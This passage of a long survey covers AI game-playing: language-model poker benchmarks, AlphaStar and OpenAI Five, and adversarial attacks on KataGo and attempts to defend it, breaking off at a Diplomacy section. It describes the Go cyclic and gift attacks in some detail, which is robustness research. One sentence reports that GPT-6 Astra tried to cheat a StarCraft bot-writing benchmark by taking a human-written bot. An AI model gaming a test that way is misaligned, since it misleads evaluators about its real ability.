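| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −17.8 |
| Slumbot (separate match) | −19.4 |
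| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 |
| Always folding | −64.6 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 |
| Always betting everything | −380.6 |

A player who always folds loses the small blind on one hand and the big blind on the next, or at most 75 bb/100. GPT-4 lost about twice what it would have lost by refusing to play. Less than three years separate it from GPT-5.3, which did about as well as Slumbot, the purpose-built program that won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018. (Slumbot's score comes from an earlier match of 150,000 hands, and the difference between the two is within the margin of error.)

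No professionals took the same test. The nearest comparison is Libratus's match in the same form of the game, where top specialists lost 14.7 bb/100, close to what GPT-5.5 lost. The comparison is loose because Libratus and GTO Wizard AI have never played each other, and one may be much stronger. But it suggests that by spring 2026 the best language models were no longer hopeless by professional standards, at least against an opponent that doesn't adapt. They were still well short of the best programs. Provost and colleagues say strong professionals typically win around 5 bb/100, so a loss of 13 is heavy.

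Language models are also expensive and slow at poker. GPT-5.4 cost $1,915 to run for 5,000 hands, about 13 times the cost of computing Pluribus's whole blueprint, and each hand took more than seven minutes.

Language models lose some hands because they misread the cards. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, usually by mistaking two cards of different suits for two of the same suit, which makes a flush look more likely than it is. GPT-4 once said that a board containing three fives showed five of a kind. Such errors would also hurt a model in a game without an opponent, such as solitaire, so only part of the shortfall in the poker scores comes from facing an adversary.

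The ranking is quite different when language models play each other. Grok 4 did barely better than always folding against GTO Wizard AI, yet it came third of ten in the Game Arena poker described earlier. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) presents that contest as a test of inferring opponents' hands and adapting to their styles. Grok 4 also came second of seven, behind Claude Opus 4.6, in a tournament series reported in *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026). That series had only 1,000 hands, and judging by the variation between sessions, only Opus's win and the last-placed Kimi K2's loss clearly exceed what luck would produce. Grok's third place in Game Arena rests on far more hands. Its aggressive style may work against weak players but fail against a strong one.

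### Expert rules and solver tools

Li and colleagues suspected that language models' poker play falls short of their knowledge of the game. A model can explain pot odds and bluffing, but in a real hand several principles conflict and it often follows the wrong one. PokerSkill is meant to fix this without further training. A conventional program reads the cards and betting, then classifies the situation using about 60 betting patterns and 23 types of hand. It gives the model only the advice that applies, which was written by poker experts on the team.

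The program also limits the model's choices. Each hand gets a budget for attack and another for defence. For example, a player who has paired the highest card on the board can typically bet in two of the three rounds after shared cards appear, and call in all three. Larger bets use more of the budget. The model picks from the actions that remain reasonable.

With PokerSkill, GPT-5.5's losses fell from 13.2 to 5.7 bb/100, Claude Opus 4.6's from 20.4 to 8.0 and Opus 4.7's from 17.0 to 8.7, reductions of 49–61%. Opus 4.7's gain could still be luck, because its score with PokerSkill has a standard error of 6.4.

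Much of the combined system's performance comes from the rules. Li and colleagues also tested the rules without a language model, always taking the first action on the list. This version lost 13.2 bb/100, exactly as much as GPT-5.5 lost without the rules. The combination did better than either part, so the model's judgement seems to add something. But always taking the first action is crude, and a better way of choosing might close part of the gap. Some of the improvement may also come from having ordinary software read the cards.

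Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the models' reasoning in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* They tested eight older or smaller models, including GPT-4o and o4-mini, in Leduc Hold'em and in limit hold'em, a version of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Every model lost to the CFR-based program in both games, over 100 hands per pairing. Some beat weaker programs that aren't designed to play an equilibrium strategy.

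The models' written reasoning had three recurring faults. It relied on rough rules of thumb. It also contained factual errors. For example, GPT-4o's reasoning described a king and a ten as weak and favored folding, although the hand had about a 60% chance of winning. Finally, the models' actions sometimes contradicted their reasoning. The small model Qwen2.5-3B correctly reasoned in favor of folding a ten and a three, then raised. Larger models made fewer such errors, although Lin and colleagues tested only 20 samples per model and used another language model to score them.

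They then tried to correct these faults by training Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on about 5,000 examples of expert play with explanations, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded actions according to their CFR regrets. Its loss to the CFR program in Leduc Hold'em fell from 68.5 chips to 34. Its explanations sounded more professional, but it still got many facts wrong.

The same small model did much better when it could use a poker solver. In ToolPoker, it learned to query the solver for the equilibrium action and the odds, and to base its explanation on the results. It lost only 3 chips to the CFR program in Leduc Hold'em and 5 in limit hold'em, where it had previously lost 101. The solver chose the moves, so this result shows that the model can use a tool reliably, not that it has become good at poker.

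The training experiment by Lin and colleagues is too small to support their conclusion that current language models are "inherently weak" at this kind of reasoning. The model was tiny by current standards, and they cite an estimate that mastering even Leduc Hold'em takes at least 400,000 examples, 80 times as many as they used. The steep improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 is also evidence against a fixed limit.

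A model could also write a poker program before the match starts. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had leading models do this and entered the programs in a six-player tournament. Claude 4 Sonnet's program won. The tournament doesn't show how good the programs were by human standards. But CFR is a published algorithm, and for a game with fixed rules, a model that codes well enough can turn part of the contest into a programming task.

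### Why a good score can hide an exploitable player

GTO Wizard AI does not learn from its opponents, so the benchmark cannot detect one kind of mistake. An example can be set in the last betting round of a hand, with 1 chip in the pot. The first player has an equal chance of holding an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and can bet 1 chip or check. The opponent holds a hand in between and can call a bet or fold.

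At equilibrium, the first player bets every unbeatable hand and half of the worthless ones, so a third of the bets are bluffs. The opponent risks 1 chip to win 2 by calling, so calling breaks even at that rate. The opponent calls half the time, so bluffing also breaks even, since a bluff wins the 1-chip pot as often as it loses the 1-chip bet.

If the first player never bluffs, an unbeatable hand earns 1 chip when the opponent folds and 2 when the opponent calls, or 1.5 on average, and a worthless hand earns nothing. The overall average is 0.75 chips, the same as for perfect play, because the missing bluffs would only have broken even. But once the opponent notices that the first player bets only with unbeatable hands, they can fold to every bet, which lowers the first player's average to 0.5.

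| First player | Opponent calls half the time | Opponent always folds | Opponent always calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Bluffs with half the worthless hands | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always bluffs | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A test against the fixed equilibrium opponent produces only the first column of results, in which all three players look perfect. Provost and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark detects actions that lose chips against a perfect opponent, such as folding a strong hand, but not good actions taken too often or too rarely. The fall in losses from 136 to 13 bb/100 therefore shows that newer models make fewer errors of the first kind, but not that an observant opponent would find them harder to exploit.

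While developing Libratus, Brown and Sandholm tried deleting the actions that its blueprint strategy rarely took. The trimmed version scored 1.8 bb/100 against Baby Tartanian8, up from −0.8, although luck could explain the change. They warn that such trimming tends to help against programs that don't adjust, but also to make the strategy more predictable and so more exploitable. The full Libratus did not use trimming in the last two rounds.

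Language models show signs of the same predictability. When GPT-5.3 faced an opening raise, it raised again only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else. An opponent who noticed could fold to the second raise with all but the strongest hands, much as in the example above. Provost and colleagues judge the models "likely highly exploitable" and say they seem to reason about the hand they hold, not the whole range of hands they might hold.

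*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) found similar habits in OpenAI models playing Liar's Poker, a bidding game about hidden digits. The models worked out probabilities and bid the same way each time. They mostly assumed that nobody was bluffing, and their written reasoning showed no attempt to adapt to the other players. Those models are now old, and predictable play doesn't always lose much. In the small betting games described earlier, even an opponent who responded optimally to GPT-6 Astra's fixed habits could win little.

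Memory might help a model notice an opponent's habits. Singla and colleagues let their models keep notes between hands and, in a separate test, let three of the models carry their notes into the next session. This seemed to help GPT-5.4 and hurt Kimi K2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but with ten sessions per condition, none of the differences was statistically significant. The best of the seven models scored 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1 for reading opponents.

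Nobody has measured how exploitable a leading language model is in the full game. Computing a best response conventionally means going through the entire game tree, as Johanson, Waugh and colleagues explain in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (2011), and the full game is too large for that. Training a program to exploit the model is possible but expensive. Li and colleagues put the price of GPT-5.5 at about $0.30 a hand, so a million practice hands would cost $300,000. Human professionals need far fewer hands to learn an opponent's habits. Having them play 10,000 hands against GPT-5.5 would cost about $3,000 in model fees, plus their pay, and would show whether their win rate rose as they learned how it plays.

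## StarCraft II and Dota 2

StarCraft II and Dota 2 are fast video games, and by April 2019 purpose-built programs had beaten top professionals at both. In StarCraft II, two players each start with a small base and a few workers. They gather resources, build armies and try to destroy all of each other's buildings. Each plays one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and call for different strategies. In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and each player controls one hero with its own abilities.

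Unlike poker, where a player makes a handful of decisions per hand and can stop to think about each, StarCraft II keeps running while a player thinks. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports about 10^26 possible choices at each step. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units, so they have to scout to learn what the opponent is building.

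CFR, the method behind Libratus, calculates how well every available action would have turned out, which is infeasible in StarCraft because there are too many actions. A StarCraft program has to learn from the games it plays, so it can miss strategies that work only when played well. Suppose it has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it will use them badly and lose more often, so it will go back to ground units and never learn how effective aircraft can be.

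StarCraft strategies also beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. A program that trains only against the current version of itself can repeat this cycle forever, learning each new counter and forgetting the previous one.

### How AlphaStar learned

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, began training its StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, by having it imitate human players. It trained a neural network to predict the next action in 971,000 recorded games by the top 22% of players, then trained it further on 16,000 wins by much stronger players. With imitation alone, AlphaStar ranked above 84% of human players.

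The program then trained by reinforcement learning, playing against other versions of itself with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. DeepMind also penalised it for straying too far from the human style, and sometimes rewarded it for following an opening taken from a human game. These measures kept less common strategies in use long enough for the program to get good at them.

The opponents came from a "league" of twelve agents that trained at the same time:

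- Three main agents, one for each race, tried to beat everyone. They spent 35% of their games on ordinary self-play, 50% on past members of the league and 15% on past opponents that gave them particular trouble.
- Three main exploiters tried only to beat the main agents. Once an exploiter beat all three in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the league saved a copy of it and reset the original to the imitation stage, so that it would look for a new weakness.
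- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that beat every member of the league. They had a 25% chance of a reset each time the league saved a copy.

The saved copies stayed in the league as frozen opponents, and there were almost 900 by the end. To choose among them, an agent A met a frozen opponent B with probability

P(B) = f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C]), where f(x) = (1 − x)^p

The sum runs over all candidate opponents C, and p is a positive number that sets how strongly the choice favors difficult opponents. For example, if an agent beats three opponents 100%, 70% and 30% of the time, it plays them in 0%, 30% and 70% of its games when p = 1, and in 0%, 16% and 84% when p = 2. Choosing opponents evenly would waste a third of the games on the one it always beats. It would also let the agent raise its average while neglecting the opponent that usually beats it. A human looking for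 a weakness would use that opponent's strategy.

Main exploiters often lose nearly every game at first, so they learn little. While they are struggling, training weights their possible opponents by f(x) = x(1 − x), where x is the exploiter's chance of winning. This favors opponents near their own level.

### What the league added

Vinyals and colleagues measured the exploiters' effect by training smaller leagues with and without them, using one map and only Protoss players.

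| League | Rating of the main agents | Population score of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

The population score is the expected result against a rival league when each side uses its least exploitable mixture of players. It rises much more than the rating, but it includes the contribution of the exploiters' strategies, while a human opponent faces a single agent. The ratings are therefore better evidence that the main agents improved. Under the paper's formula, a 284-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of about 76%. However, some of the test opponents came from a full league run, which may have favored agents trained in a similar league.

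In another comparison, agents trained by pure self-play had almost the same rating as agents that also played past opponents (1519 and 1540), but they had forgotten more about how to beat their earlier versions. Their win rate against the past version they did worst against averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the others.

Human data mattered even more than the exploiters. Without it, AlphaStar reached a rating of only 149, below the 418 of the game's "Very Easy" computer opponent. So AlphaStar doesn't show that a program can master StarCraft II through self-play alone, as CFR can master poker.

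### AlphaStar against people

The final version of AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online ladder. DeepMind limited it to 22 actions every five seconds and gave it a camera view that, like a human player's, showed only part of the map in full. It took about 110 milliseconds to act on each observation and averaged 370 milliseconds between observations.

AlphaStar's ratings were 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. All three are in Grandmaster, the top league, and above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server, but not above the best professionals. To check their method, Vinyals and colleagues computed the rating of Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional who advised the project, and got 6,334.

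AlphaStar's final ratings are based on 30 games per race against opponents who didn't know they were playing it. Vinyals and colleagues say that games under these conditions don't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play. An earlier round of ladder games ended early because AlphaStar lost its anonymity after 50 games.

Better evidence on adaptation comes from an earlier version and a single game. In December 2018 that version beat TLO 5–0 and then Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the world's strongest players, also 5–0. Scientific American reports that critics considered these matches unfair. The program could see everything visible on the map without moving a camera. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (January 2019), the agents were also drawn from the league without replacement, so a human who spotted a flaw in one game would have met a different agent in the next.

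On 24 January 2019 MaNa won a live game against an AlphaStar prototype that had to use the camera. According to The Escapist, MaNa had noticed from the previous games that AlphaStar tended to move its units as one group. While AlphaStar's huge army was on its way to MaNa's base, MaNa flew a couple of units into AlphaStar's base. They were too weak to be a serious threat, but AlphaStar turned the whole army round to deal with them. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* calls this a blatant failure to manage its units sensibly.

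The prototype had trained for only seven days, and one loss is weak evidence of how often MaNa would have won. But DeepMind had rated it above 7,000 internally, almost as strong as the version without a camera. That rating came from games against other agents, which apparently didn't exploit the habit that MaNa found.

The final version trained for much longer and in a different league, so it may not have had the same flaw. In DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (October 2019), MaNa still says he can spot some of its weaknesses. The later paper *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports training exploiters that were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's, which also suggests that AlphaStar's league missed some.

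### OpenAI Five and its public arena

In 2017 OpenAI let people at a tournament look for weaknesses in an early one-on-one version of its Dota 2 program. They played more than 1,000 games against it and found several tricks that worked. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* describes one in which the player repeatedly lured the game's computer-controlled soldiers into a chase until dozens were following.

OpenAI Five, which played the full team version of Dota 2, trained against a simpler mix of opponents than AlphaStar did. It played its current self in 80% of games and older versions in the other 20%, with no exploiters. In August 2018 it won a best-of-three match against a team of very strong players. The human team won the third game, after the audience had deliberately picked bad heroes for the program (OpenAI, 2018, *OpenAI Five Benchmark*).

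On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in a restricted version of Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the game allowed only 17 of the 117 heroes and left out items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts chose what the program's heroes bought. The program also took in everything visible at once, while a human has to click around the map to see it all.

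From 18 to 21 April 2019, anyone could play against OpenAI Five online. Its learning was switched off, so a trick that worked once would keep working. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams, or 99.4%. Human teams abandoned 3,140 of those games, which OpenAI counted as wins for the program. Without them, it won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%.

Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten and that three others won three in a row. These figures are inconsistent. If one team won ten games, the other 28 shared 32, too few for each to have won at least once and three of them to have won three. One team clearly learned to beat the program repeatedly, but OpenAI's totals imply that at least 24 of the 29 won only once.

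WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that the first human victory came after about 459 games, and that only three teams had won after 1,000. Another 26 won in the remaining 6,257 games, a slightly higher rate that could reflect learning, stronger teams or luck. Most people had little time to learn. GamesBeat reports an average of two and a half hours of play, or about three full games. The arena is therefore good evidence that the program had few weaknesses that a strong team would find quickly by chance, but weak evidence about what a professional team could have found in a month.

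OpenAI Five was also far from perfect play. Berner and colleagues used the project's final methods to train a second version from scratch, with about 20% of the computing power. The new version won over 98% of its games against the one that had defeated OG.

### What mastery cost

OpenAI (2019), in *OpenAI Five defeats Dota 2 world champions*, says OpenAI Five played about 45,000 years of Dota against itself over ten months. A professional who played eight hours a day for 15 years would accumulate five years of play. Training used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing, or roughly 7 × 10^22 calculations. AlphaStar's twelve agents each trained on 32 of Google's AI chips for 44 days, a total of about 46 chip-years. Pluribus computed its blueprint strategy for poker in eight days on one server.

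All this practice produced a narrow skill. When OpenAI tried to expand the pool to 25 heroes, several weeks of training made the program better than about 95% of players with them, but not as good as professionals. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) describes AlphaStar's performance in situations unlike its training as unverified. Berner and colleagues expect their methods to work for any two-team zero-sum game that can run in hundreds of thousands of parallel simulations, but few contests outside games meet that condition.

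### Language models at StarCraft

General language models have been trained on text about StarCraft but haven't had this practice, and none came close to good human players in the 2026 tests. The best StarCraft II result is in *JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). GPT-6 Astra set goals about once a minute, a much faster model called JEV chose among the available commands, and ordinary code carried them out. This system won all four of its games against the built-in computer opponent at levels where the opponent doesn't cheat, including two at the hardest of those levels. It lost its only game at the next level up, where the opponent can see more of the map.

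DeepMind rated the built-in "Elite" opponent, apparently the same as that hardest fair level, about as strong as a human in the gold league, the third-lowest of seven. AlphaStar beat it in 95% of games after training by imitation alone. Ma and colleagues' system was much worse at small battles, where each unit needs separate control, and won only 7 of 105.

Slowness causes many of the losses. For *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow had language-model agents play one another live at Brood War, the older StarCraft game, in 171 matches. GPT-6 Astra won all 18 of its games at the highest reasoning setting tested, but took only about 13 actions a minute, compared with more than 300 for StarCraft II professionals. Some agents spent dozens of seconds deciding how to respond to one enemy worker in their base. Swerdlow judged that none of them played above beginner level, though no humans took part in the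 ranking.

A model can avoid the time pressure by writing a program that plays for it. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave nine models an hour each to write a Brood War bot and test it in practice games. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, but its bots won only 7% of games against three of the strongest human-written ones. *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft* (Lane, 2026) reports that the same model tried to gain an advantage by taking a human-written bot. Because an hour is very little time, the result is better evidence of how fast models can develop a strategy than of the best they could do.

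Scores in this contest had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, although nine models are too few to say much about the relationship. The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the strongest bots. GPT-6 Astra began playing these bots early in the hour, while its own bot was still losing. But Claude Fable 5.1 came close to third place despite practising almost entirely against weaker bots.

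## Go programs and the strategies that beat them

The people who played AlphaStar and OpenAI Five had little time to look for weaknesses. In Go, researchers trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. It played about a million games, mostly against frozen copies of KataGo, and learned to beat it while remaining a poor Go player.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group, and the opponent captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

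KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves for a position and estimates the chance of winning. A search then explores possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move. Without search, KataGo plays like a weak professional. With 512 visits, its estimated rating is about 650 points above the top human's, enough to win about 98% of games under the Elo formula.

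### Training an attacker

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, adapted KataGo's own training method to produce an exploiter:

- The attacker plays against a frozen KataGo and learns only from its own moves, because its job is to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
- When the attacker looks ahead, it asks KataGo's network what KataGo would play. Ordinary self-play assumes that the opponent thinks as the player does. The attacker can show the network any position but cannot see its internal numbers.
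- The attacker's network starts out random, which encourages it to look for weaknesses instead of becoming a slightly better KataGo.
- Its first opponents are early, weak versions of KataGo. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to later versions, and then to versions that search more.

The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. Under the scoring rules KataGo used, a player gets no points for territory that still has enemy stones in it. The attacker left stones scattered through KataGo's territory, and KataGo, apparently treating them as dead, passed and lost. The attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. But KataGo could beat it with a modest amount of search or a hand-written rule against passing too early. Wang and colleagues added the rule to KataGo and trained a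 second attacker.

### The cyclic attack

The second attacker's strategy, known as the cyclic attack, has four steps:

1. The attacker builds a small group that looks dead by normal standards, and lets KataGo take most of the rest of the board.
2. KataGo surrounds the small group, and its own stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside.
4. KataGo fails to defend the ring, and the attacker captures all of it, which decides the game.

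In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. The attacker began its encirclement at move 74, and KataGo could have saved its ring of stones until move 189. The expert judged that even someone with a few months' experience might have found the saving move. In most games, KataGo's estimate stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that such programs struggle to judge groups that loop back on themselves, which are very rare in normal games.

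More search helps KataGo, but not enough. Wang and colleagues report these results for the attacker, which used only 600 visits per move itself:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With ten million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The researchers also picked five games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, returned to the last position in each where it could still have won, and gave it a billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five.

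### People against the attacker, and with it

A Go novice on the team beat the attacker twice. The attacker then played over 2,300 games against the public on the KGS Go server and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best professionals, and a novice beats the attacker, a cycle like rock-paper-scissors.

The team's Go expert, Kellin Pelrine, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot, then the strongest available on KGS. He also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start. A professional given that advantage would beat practically anyone. Like OpenAI Five in its public arena, the bot did not learn between games.

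A 2026 match gives an idea of how large those nine stones are. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), the organisers gave Shin, the world's top player, two free stones and extra time against KataGo to make the chances roughly equal. Shin won, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Shin Jin-seo rallies to beat KataGo*. Pelrine won even though he gave KataGo nine stones, but he faced a different version of the program, so the comparison is rough.

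People have also used the cyclic attack to beat several other top programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt. The attacking program, which was trained only against KataGo, won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 4% against ELF OpenGo.

### Why Go should be an easy case for defence

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to remove the weakness. They expected Go to be unusually favorable to the defender, for several reasons. Go programs are already far better than people, and an attacker can only make legal moves. The game is zero-sum, and every practice game already has an opponent trying to win. Training an image classifier to resist doctored pictures can make it worse at ordinary ones, but Go has no such trade-off, because a player who always finds the best move is safe against everyone. Finally, the defenders knew what the attack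 looked like, and a beginner can easily learn to stop it.

Tseng and colleagues wanted a program that doesn't make losing mistakes a human could easily correct, and that takes a lot of computing to beat. A program fails the first aim if an ordinary player who took over at the critical moment would do better. The second aim is close to the "adversary's work" half of the two-axis measure of intelligence described earlier.

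### Three defences

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-made positions with a cyclic attack under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, reports that by May 2023 KataGo beat the original attacker in 94% of games even without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the same network when that network searched with 4,096 visits.

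Tseng and colleagues attacked two later versions of KataGo, from December 2023 and May 2024. Against the first, they found a new cyclic attack and a completely different one called the "gift attack", which *Beyond the Board* (2024) explains for general readers. In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason. It then tries to recapture, but the move would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. The attacker uses the delay to rescue a group that had been dead. The gift attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but did much worse against deeper search.

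KataGo's developer added positions from the gift and cyclic attacks to the program's training. Against the May 2024 version, the gift attacker's win rate fell to 0% and the cyclic attacker's fell from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker, which won 75% of its games.

The second defence alternated between training KataGo and training the attacker for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. With a moderate amount of search, each new version of KataGo won most of its games against every earlier attacker, but rarely all of them. The final attacker still won most of its games against the final defender at 4,096 visits.

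The defensive training also made KataGo weaker in ordinary games. The original beat the final defended version in 66% of them at 4,096 visits, a difference of about 107 rating points, though the defended version was still far stronger than any human. This trade-off is not inherent in Go, since a perfect player would be both robust to attack and strong in ordinary games.

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board. Its developer suspected that the network had learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule failed on large rings of stones. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program reached roughly the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker, without retraining,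 beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and a retrained attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

The computing figures come from the longer version of the paper, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), and are in GPU-days, each equal to one day of work by one V100 graphics chip. For each defended program, the table shows the most successful cyclic attacker that the researchers trained specifically against it. The old attackers' results come from various search depths.

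| Defended program | Old attacker's win rate | New attacker, 4,096 visits | New attacker, 65,536 visits | Extra training for the new attacker (GPU-days) | Attacker's total training as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 27% | 1,098 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% | 75% | 56% | 293 | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | About 3% | 59% | 42% | 1,005 | 26% |
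| Vision transformer | 2.5% | – | 78% | 409 | 467% |

The last figure looks odd because the transformer program had only 563 GPU-days of training, while the attacker started with 2,223 from the original. The attacker's additional training took fewer GPU-days than the transformer's training.

None of the defences met the first aim. Tseng and colleagues judge that an amateur could have made the correct defensive move almost every time. Pelrine also reproduced several of the new attacks by hand.

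### Did the attacks become more expensive?

Every defended program lost regularly to a newly trained attacker. The defences may still have made the programs harder to attack, but the evidence on that is mixed.

The best evidence that training KataGo on cyclic positions raised the compute needed to beat it comes from games with deep search. After about 1,200 GPU-days of training, the original attacker won 94% of games at 4,096 visits against a KataGo that had not trained on those positions. Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker against the nine-round version, starting from an early attacker that had not yet discovered the cyclic attack. After 1,400 GPU-days, it won only 4% of games at the same depth and had stopped improving. A second attacker, which started from the original cyclic one, reached 5%.

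The attackers in rounds five to nine also used more computing time than the first round's attacker, but only reached opponents with fewer visits. The first attacker advanced to opponents with 1,024 visits in 238 GPU-days. Those in rounds five to eight used between 304 and 862 GPU-days each, and none got past opponents with 64 visits. The ninth reached opponents with 512 visits after 1,005 GPU-days. These figures are only a rough guide because the researchers changed some settings between rounds and stopped several runs early.

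Other results suggest that the computing needed for a successful attack hardly rose. At 256 visits, the fresh attacker won over 60% of games after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attacker reached that rate against undefended KataGo. The May 2024 version of KataGo had more defensive training than the December 2023 version, but took about a quarter as much extra computing to beat. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to a slow training schedule and bad luck in the earlier attack, rather than to a real difference between the versions.

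If luck matters that much, a stalled attacker is weak evidence of safety. The original attacker also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The nine-round version is probably harder to beat when it searches deeply, but a handful of training runs is too few to reliably estimate how much compute an attacker would need.

Defending against a known attack, however, takes little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. KataGo's own defence used even less. The May 2024 version had about 18,400 GPU-days of training after the cyclic positions were introduced, but if only a few tenths of a percent of that went on those positions, the defence took less than 100 GPU-days. This makes the first defence a weak test of what training can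 do.

Finding enough different attacks to train KataGo on takes a lot of computation, because it generalises so poorly from one to the next. The nine attackers varied the size and shape of the group inside the ring. A person who can stop one can almost certainly stop them all, but KataGo had to learn each variation more or less separately. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest either more efficient ways to find attacks or training that generalises from fewer examples. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that could help with the first, since it finds situations an agent handles badly without needing to train an attacker. An attacker would still have to steer a real game into such a situation.

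### Self-play as a suspect

Since convolutional networks have largely been ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that practises only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so it doesn't learn to build a ring or defend against one. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, as in AlphaStar's league, but did not test this. They also don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

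They also tested the transformer program at many points during its training, along with a small convolutional program for comparison. Both programs became more vulnerable to the original attacker as they became stronger at ordinary Go.

An observation by Wang and colleagues may help explain this. Partway through training, their attacker consistently beat later versions of KataGo playing without search, but did worse against a very early one. Like a human beginner, the early version made many unnecessary defensive moves, and some of them happened to save it, though it seemed no better at seeing the trap. A stronger player stops making these moves, so it has to recognise when the danger is real.

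### KataGo since 2024

The KataGo project is still training new networks with volunteers' computers, and by 2026 the current run had produced more than 95 million training games. Its strongest network, from April 2026, is much larger than those Tseng and colleagues attacked. KataGo's developers have since added experimental support for training transformers.

The published tests by Tseng and colleagues stop at the May 2024 version, so they can't show whether the newest networks still have the weakness. Ordinary ratings can't either, because they come from games between KataGo networks, which may all share it. A retest could start from the existing attackers, as the 2024 one did. It would probably need more than 293 GPU-days, since each practice game against a larger network takes more computation, but it would show whether two more years of training had increased the computation needed for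 an attack.

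## Diplomacy and other games of talk and betrayal

Unlike Go players, Diplomacy players spend most of the game talking to their opponents. In this board game, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War and compete for territories called supply centers. A player who holds more than half of them wins. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, then all reveal their orders at once, and they are free to break any promise they made.

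The powers start out roughly equal, and a unit usually needs another unit's support to push an enemy out of a territory. The supporting unit can belong to another player, so a player who wants to grow needs allies. But only one player can win outright, so many alliances end in a surprise attack, which players call a stab.

Diplomacy rewards the social skills of deceiving other players, detecting their deceptions and keeping useful alliances. It also rewards tactical skill at moving units, and a win does not show which of these skills produced it.

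### How Cicero worked

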